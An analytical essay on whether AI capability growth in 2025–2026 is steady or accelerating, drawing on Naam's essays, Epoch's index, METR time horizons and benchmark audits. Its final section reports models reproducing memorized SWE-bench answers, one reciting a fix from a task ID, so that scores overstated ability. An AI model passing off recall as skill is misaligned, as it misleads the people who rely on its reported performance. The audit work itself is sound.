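Some people think AI will keep improving at roughly its current fast pace, even as it does more and more of its own research. They reject both the idea that progress is running out and the idea that it has begun to speed itself up. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, made the fullest case for this view in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he expects AI to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers, like formal mathematics. But he doubts that this will lead to runaway growth in general ability.

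### Naam's argument

According to Anthropic's figures, its models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of the company's research tasks, though they complete none entirely on their own. Naam argues that if help on that scale made progress accelerate, capability measures should have risen faster in 2026. Naam saw no sign of that, and Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since September 2024.

He then turns to a chart OpenAI published that month. OpenAI grouped its researchers' real tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and recorded how often its models finished them without human help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that success drops to 80% when tasks reach roughly 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for January to July.

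Benchmarks suggest a much longer time horizon. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam extends this to newer models with a rule of thumb that five extra points on Epoch's index double the time horizon. That gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the 15 minutes on OpenAI's chart. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he concedes the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

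We can't infer much about the pace of progress from the size of this gap. If the horizon on real tasks is one-sixteenth as long as the horizon on benchmarks, and both double every four months, ability on real tasks trails by 16 months but grows just as fast.

The lack of growth between January and July is more relevant. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon should have nearly tripled in six months. Researchers probably hand over harder and vaguer jobs as models improve, so the success rate can stay level while ability rises. If the jobs had stayed the same, the chart would suggest that AI's ability to do research had stalled, which is a stronger claim than Naam makes. To find out whether ability rose, OpenAI would have to give July's models the tasks from January.

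Naam also argues that AI activity has grown far more than useful work. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take over 1,000 times as many tokens. The number of experiments may understate the benefit, though, because agents could also have helped researchers design better ones.

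Naam tentatively estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his "strength" corresponds to b, the measure of feedback that has to reach 1, then b is now between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. A b of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress only 11–25% faster than it would otherwise be, which would be hard to spot in a noisy index, while a b of 0.56 would more than double the pace. One assumption could account for most of the difference, since the 0.56 falls to 0.19 if AI's productivity gain applies only to staff.

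### How more help can leave the pace unchanged

Suppose a laboratory puts 1,000 units of effort into research in a year and each advance takes 100 units, so it makes ten advances. The next year, AI agents raise the total effort to 2,000, but the easiest ideas are gone and each advance takes 200, so the laboratory makes ten again. In the third year it has 4,000 units, each advance takes 400, and it still makes ten.

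By then AI does three quarters of the work, but the pace has not changed. Without its agents, the laboratory would make only two or three advances a year. Progress can therefore stay steady even when AI is extremely useful. Naam says Anthropic itself describes more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current rate of progress. The chip industry kept to its schedule in the same way.

The difficulty of new advances tends to grow at the same rate as research effort, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose every ten advances double the effort that the next one takes. If total effort doubles each year, the pace settles at ten advances a year. If effort quadruples each year, it settles at 20. A single extra doubling of effort speeds up research for a few years and yields ten additional advances in total, after which the pace returns to its old level.

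In this example, the pace of progress depends on how fast effort grows, not on how much effort there is. AI help that grows at a constant rate therefore produces steady progress, and progress keeps accelerating only if the growth rate keeps rising.

That could happen if AI becomes able to replace researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes an estimate by Dwarkesh Patel that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human, because it would work about ten times as fast and never take time off. A laboratory that could run many of them might increase its research effort far faster than the problems got harder.

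Naam replies that large numbers of agents can solve many problems sooner but help less with harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as more agents are added. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume, in a model Naam cites, that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

At best, the experiments with larger teams suggest that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. A fixed gain can't keep up with problems that get harder by a fixed percentage. For example, if research output goes from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 while the output needed to maintain the pace rises by 10% each time, from 10 to 11, 12.1 and 13.3, the shortfall keeps growing. Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and that he would like more data. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem,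 a famous open question in mathematics, and it isn't clear how far a much smaller team would have got.

*Lossy self-improvement*, published by Interconnects, argues that although AI will become central to its own development, laboratories are likely to see more waste and repetition as they add agents and computing power. It also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each step towards understanding intelligence would make the next one harder.

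Another limit is the time it takes to complete the loop once, for example to train a new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this period shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building a successor always takes at least a month, this most extreme kind of explosion can't happen, but progress could still accelerate, and even grow faster than exponentially.

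### The jump of spring 2026

Early in 2026, progress seemed to be speeding up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos followed two months later. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several possible explanations:

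- **Noise.** One model is too little evidence of a new trend.
- **Catching up.** Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may simply have closed the gap.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. Anthropic couldn't keep making increases like that every few months.
- **General agentic skill.** Once a model can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks that take weeks, it may also manage tasks that take months. Task lengths would then grow faster even if AI contributed nothing to research.
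- **A feedback loop.** AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd thought the feedback loop was too weak to explain the jump. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the figure at about 1.6. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace. Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were noise, catching up and a large training run, but that it was too early to rule anything out.

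A reader of Todd's post questioned the argument about general skill, arguing that junior programmers who can complete a task of several weeks don't automatically become good at leading a project that takes years.

Outside estimates placed Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, even though Anthropic's index showed a jump. Another reader explained that the estimates came from the same Anthropic data, converted to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's past trend but roughly in line with the industry's, as you would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

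Todd suggested checking whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks with 80% success when METR tested it. Naam's September essay gives METR's result as three hours, and his November essay gives it as four. Both figures are well short of six hours, but a large improvement on the one hour Opus 4.6 had managed a couple of months earlier.

### A single rise in the rate

A variant of the steady view holds that progress accelerated only once, in 2024, when reasoning models raised the rate, and that the pace has been constant since. On this view, the long-run chart shows an acceleration even though progress is now steady.

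The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist extended this explanation to individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, after METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough at the time. Large-scale reasoning training could likewise explain Anthropic's speed-up, which came a year or so later.

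Suppose, for example, that OpenAI doubles its yearly gain from 7 points to 14 in 2024, and Anthropic doubles its own from 8 to 16 in late 2025. The frontier follows whichever company is ahead, so its rate rises from about 8 points a year to 14 and then 16. Someone looking only at Anthropic in 2026 would see that its pace had doubled, but the frontier would have sped up only slightly since 2024.

However, two jumps of similar size can have different causes. It is also unclear why a new training method would permanently raise the rate of progress instead of improving models once. A plausible explanation is that developers kept increasing the compute they used for reasoning training. But if Ord is right that they can't keep doing this so cheaply, the rate could fall again.

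### Evidence since November

The main evidence against the steady view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. According to thezvi, the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

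The change may look larger than it is because of the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a less authoritative summary, reports that the measured speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Both points are compatible with Anthropic catching up, but even 1.4 times would be an acceleration.

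Naam responded on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of this to catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much of it is due to AI.

His essay also draws on new company data. He estimates that models complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure. But METR's task lengths are based on a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would cut the gap to about threefold, or seven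 months of progress if task length doubles every four months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmarks implied, although harder assignments could again partly explain this.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking personally. Sceptics objected that Anthropic's redactions left too little evidence in METR's report, or that Anthropic's capability growth seemed to come from compute spending that was growing even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't fully answer the second objection, because the same spending also buys chips for experiments and for running agents.

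On 20 November METR published an evaluation of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly, but that this progress is getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement alone doesn't count against the view that progress is fast but steady, because that view also predicts it.

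Anthropic's results in 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations, unless developers deliberately slow down. If the company was mainly catching up, its pace should fall back towards the industry's. If reasoning training caused a one-time increase in its pace, the pace should stay near its new level as long as that training can keep expanding. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the pace should keep rising.

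## Have capability measures sped up or slowed down?

The main public measures of AI capability rose faster after 2024 than before it, and none of the broad measures has flattened. It is less clear whether the pace has changed again since then, partly because METR's time horizon, the best-known measure, can no longer measure the strongest models precisely.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. Epoch AI writes in its impact report for 2025 that the index uses at least four scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks.

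Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 88%. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to score, the old model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the newer one is two units above it, so they are three units apart. The newer model also scores 12% on a hard benchmark, which puts it two units below that benchmark's difficulty. A third model, never tested on the easy benchmark, scores 50% on the hard one, so it is two units better than the newer model and five units better than the old one.

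Epoch makes these comparisons for all models and benchmarks at once, and also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI point means only a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

If few models were tested on both of two neighbouring benchmarks, the link between those benchmarks is less reliable, and an error there shifts the scores of every model on the far side of it. Scores also change as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 points in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September 2026 data, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

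The table lists some models that held the record among reasoning or non-reasoning models at release, based on Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
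| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

This series came closest to a stall in 2023. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, though the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could have been larger. Other developers improved quickly in the meantime. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.7 in February 2023, and its Llama 3-70B scored 122.6 fourteen months later. The record was probably flat more because OpenAI had a long lead than because the field had stopped progressing.

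Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That analysis goes back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain. Its September analysis starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out those years. In that analysis, non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year and reasoning models gained 14.

Reasoning models could easily have produced the fitted break in April 2024, even though OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. They brought a jump as well as a faster trend. On the day the first ones came out, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early 2024. A single unbroken line with one bend has to bend somewhere near that crossing, months before the jump.

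Any apparent change of pace since September 2024 is too small to count for much, because each recent score is uncertain by around three points either way. A line through only the last seven of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, from October 2025 to June 2026, rises by about 18 points a year, which might be an early sign of a second acceleration. But the line looks steeper because the first of those seven, GPT-5 Pro, was about two points below the long trend. Starting one model earlier, with GPT-5, lowers the figure to about 17 points a year.

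Predicting a new model's score is a fairer test. Extended to 3 September 2026, Epoch's line gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored it at 167. This is slightly above the line and well inside the range, so the index gives no good reason to think that the pace of progress at the frontier had changed by then.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

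In April 2026 Epoch AI published a study of whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools.

The researchers compared eight curves. In the formulas, t is time, y is capability, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

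| Curve | Formula for y | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once to reasoning models and once to the rest | A jump and a one-time change of pace |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b allowed to change once | Steady progress, or one change of pace |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Acceleration that gradually weakens |
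| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Yearly gains that grow by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Gains that become infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line does, even if the extra bend only follows noise. Epoch therefore ranked the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's prediction error on later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, until it ran out of data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

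A single straight line predicted progress less well than the best alternatives on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

To check whether the result depended on which models they counted, the researchers repeated the analysis with only record-setting models, and then with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another version, they filled in the days between records with a sloping line, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The overall conclusion was the same in every version.

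But the success of the winning pair of lines is partly hindsight. To draw them, you have to know which models are reasoning models, and in June 2024 there weren't any. A forecaster at that date could have drawn a bent curve but not this pair. "Reasoning" is also a loose label. Epoch notes that developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, which makes it hard to say which change caused the improvement.

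The two lines support the view that progress sped up once and has been steady since. But they don't rule out continuing acceleration, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures almost as well. Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML V2, with no sign of acceleration. This may be because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, or because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up may be narrower than the other measures suggest. The three measures that showed acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning.

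### How METR's time horizon works

Second Thoughts describes the three sets of tasks in the original suite behind METR's time horizon. One had 66 small steps from software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST had longer, self-contained software tasks with unambiguous instructions. RE-Bench had research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR pays people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

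chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is 50%.

The same curve also gives the longest task a model completes 80% of the time. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 63 minutes at 80% and 14.5 hours, or nearly two working days, at 50%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.53, which means the success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer.

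The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 37 seconds, so the first was between six and seven times as long as the second. For Opus 4.6, it was 14 times as long. Between those two models, the 50% horizon doubled about every 4.4 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.2. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who can't easily check a model's work.

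The next table gives the 50% horizon for some leading models. METR (2026) published the first four values in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that used more tasks and a new testing system. The last two values are more recent.

| Model | Released or announced | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
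| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Opus 4.6 has a lower value here than in February because METR corrected its modelling in March 2026. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The cut from 14.5 hours to 12 amounts to only about one month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

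### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and measuring it requires plenty of tasks around that length. Without them, the estimate depends on extending a fitted curve past the data.

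The gentle slope makes this worse. Suppose a model's success rate falls with task length as Opus 4.6's does. If it passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 17 hours. If it passes 70%, the horizon is about 40 hours. On 20 such tasks, that is a difference of two successes, which by the usual arithmetic would count as more than one doubling, or about five months of progress.

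METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview means that the model had reached the limit of what METR could measure. The step from 12 hours to 16 therefore doesn't show that progress slowed after Opus 4.6, even though it looks small in the table. METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they weren't robust, so they can't show whether progress slowed either.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

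Longer tasks help with the ceiling, but METR has to estimate how long many of them would take a person, because timing people on projects that last weeks is slow and expensive. The estimates may be reasonable, but a time horizon based on them is less reliable than one based on the times people actually took.

### How much the human timings matter

The human times are rough even for shorter tasks. Some tasks had only a few successful attempts, and some had none, so METR used an estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger, and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the code and its documentation are public.

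The horizon estimates are uncertain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a reported 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the number of doublings between any two models stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects short and long tasks differently.

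One such error, which ErnestScribbler raises and outsiders can't check, is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would finish faster than an ordinary programmer, so their times would understate the newest models' horizons and make progress look slower than it was.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

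This could have created part of the acceleration of 2024. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in early 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in February 2025. The best models crossed the easy stretch in between just as the trend seemed to steepen, so a steady rise in ability would have looked like faster progress.

The easy stretch may have exaggerated the jump in 2024, but the faster pace of 2025 seems real. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 in less than a year, doubling about every 97 days. Before the easy stretch, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, it doubled only about every seven months. The easy stretch can't explain the recent growth, because all of it happened beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian finds METR's assumption close to correct.

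### Why the start date changes the answer

METR calculated the doubling time in January for three different starting points. The end date and the method were the same each time.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295 hours |

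The three figures describe the same chart but lead to very different forecasts. If a model can handle one-hour tasks today, in two years it could handle tasks that take a person about a day and a half at the slowest pace, or more than seven working weeks at the fastest.

One reason for the difference is that progress sped up. A line fitted to seven years of data averages the slow years with the fast ones, so it understates the recent pace. The early years are mostly unhelpful for estimating how fast models are improving now.

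The other reason is the choice of starting point. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had almost the same horizon, about 4 minutes, although they came out nearly a year apart. The horizon doubled about every 150 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but about every 100 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. Both calculations cover almost the same progress, but the second leaves out the flat year before Claude 3 Opus.

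Whether to include that year depends on why it was flat. If releases happened to be sparse in 2023, some of the gains in 2024 were catching up, and a fit that starts in 2024 treats them as part of the normal pace. If developers found a better method in 2024, the flat year belongs to an earlier trend and should be left out. The ECI was also nearly flat between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the pause wasn't just a quirk of METR's tasks. But both measures rely on the same models, and neither shows which explanation is right.

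Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the end date. The 89-day figure predates the March correction and uses only models released before February 2026. Later estimates are closer to four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The increase from three months to four doesn't show that progress slowed in early 2026, because the estimates use different success rates and versions of the data.

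A more careful way to look for a recent change is to compare two periods of equal length and check whether the result holds when the boundary moves by a few months. On the ECI, the apparent speed-up since October 2025 shrinks when the period starts one model earlier. METR's measure can't support a proper comparison for 2026, because the newest models are beyond the range where it works well.

### Hacking tasks

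The UK AI Security Institute also tracks how well models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models performed above the previous trend.

This is the clearest sign in a public measure that progress sped up again in 2026. It would be more convincing if it covered a wider range of work. In a hacking test, a program can check whether the model got into the target, and the same kind of automatic checking has helped models improve so quickly at programming and mathematics. A few unusually capable models can also put a short series above its trend for several months without changing the long-run pace.

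### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Researchers designed several recent benchmarks to be far too hard for the models of the time. The table shows how quickly scores rose on four of them.

| Benchmark | Content | Earlier top score | Later top score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 54.2%, December 2025 | 95%, September 2026 | 9 months |
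| ARC-AGI-3 | Interactive puzzles | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 41%, December 2025 | 53%, June 2026 | 6 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed difficult for AI models for just over a year. The first score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) and covers the original 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected the set, and Vellum, a software company, cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version. Most of the rise came in a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Fable 5 reached 88% that June.

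On the ECI, Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher than Opus 4.5, which is a little under 11 months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. That is fast for models released half a year apart, and is consistent with Anthropic catching up. The jump from under 10% to 88% on the benchmark was far more dramatic because the models were passing through the steep middle of its curve.

Buntz (2025) gives the December scores in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, but warns that the developers reported them and nobody had yet verified them. The September score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. Models could solve almost none of that benchmark's puzzles in spring 2025, and about a year and a half later they had nearly saturated it.

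ARC-AGI-3 replaced its predecessor in March 2026, and people can solve all of its puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both benchmarks, gave Astra a score of 62.7% under the conditions it uses to compare models. ARC-AGI-3 soon stopped being an example of something AI can't do, but at that score it can still distinguish better models from worse ones.

Humanity's Last Exam remains the furthest from saturation. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 53% in June, more than seven points ahead of the next model. Fable 5.1 reached 65% in September, according to Journal du Net, but with access to tools. At these levels, a plateau would be decent evidence of a stall, but scores were still rising.

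These lifetimes are better evidence of the level of capability than of its rate of growth, because they depend on how hard and how varied the questions are. In roughly six months, the top score rose by about 62 points on ARC-AGI-3 and 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, but that doesn't mean progress was five times as fast in the kind of thinking ARC-AGI-3 tests.

Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index could also be read as evidence of a stall. Vellum lists scores of 68.1 for Fable 5, 67.2 for Fable 5.1 and 67.0 for Astra, so by that measure the best coding agent in September was no better than the one released in June. Yet on a test of moving databases from one system to another, Astra scored 63.9%, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Three months is too short for either result to show a trend.

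Benchmark scores can miss some improvements, such as gains in speed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gain of about seven points is modest, but in OpenAI's simulations Astra also took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75.

### Which measures are faster, steady or unreadable

Most of the measures that cover a long enough period show the 2024 speed-up. There is much less evidence for a further change in 2026.

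| Measure | After 2024 compared with before | 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Faster | Steady, possibly a little faster |
| METR's time horizon | Faster, though the easy 2–30 minute stretch may exaggerate the change | Unreadable above 16 hours |
| Epoch's mathematics index | Faster | Not tested separately |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady, with little early data | Not tested separately |
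| UK cyber tasks | Too short a series | Faster |
| Individual hard benchmarks | Unreadable | Unreadable |

A slowdown in 2026 is hard to reconcile with these results. A large one would have shown up in the ECI by September, and the cyber results suggest a speedup. A modest slowdown in work that computers can't easily check could have gone unnoticed, because the long-running measures include so little of it.

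A recent acceleration could also be partly hidden, since public measures leave out models that companies haven't released.

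## Do higher scores mean more capable systems?

Critics often object that capability scores can rise without models becoming more useful. Audits of popular tests partly support this, showing that some scores depend on remembered answers, faulty questions or the software around the model. But developers who adopt newer coding tools write and release more software, so at least in programming, usefulness has risen along with the scores. Effects on companies' productivity and profits are much smaller.

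### Remembered answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was the standard programming benchmark until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code without seeing the tests used to grade the change. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

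By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to be stalling, as the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looks for the cause. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but gives the function another name fails.

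Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points, however much it improved. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, though, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it wrote that a later version of the software had added the setting the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce task descriptions or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and exact fix when given only the task's ID number.

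The 31 tasks were worth 6 points, as much as the top score had gained in six months. The two faults also make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't give, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage, so a higher score near the top may only reflect more memorization. Memorization makes progress look faster only if newer models have memorized more than older ones. OpenAI thinks this was increasingly the case, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

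OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after a second audit. The top score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

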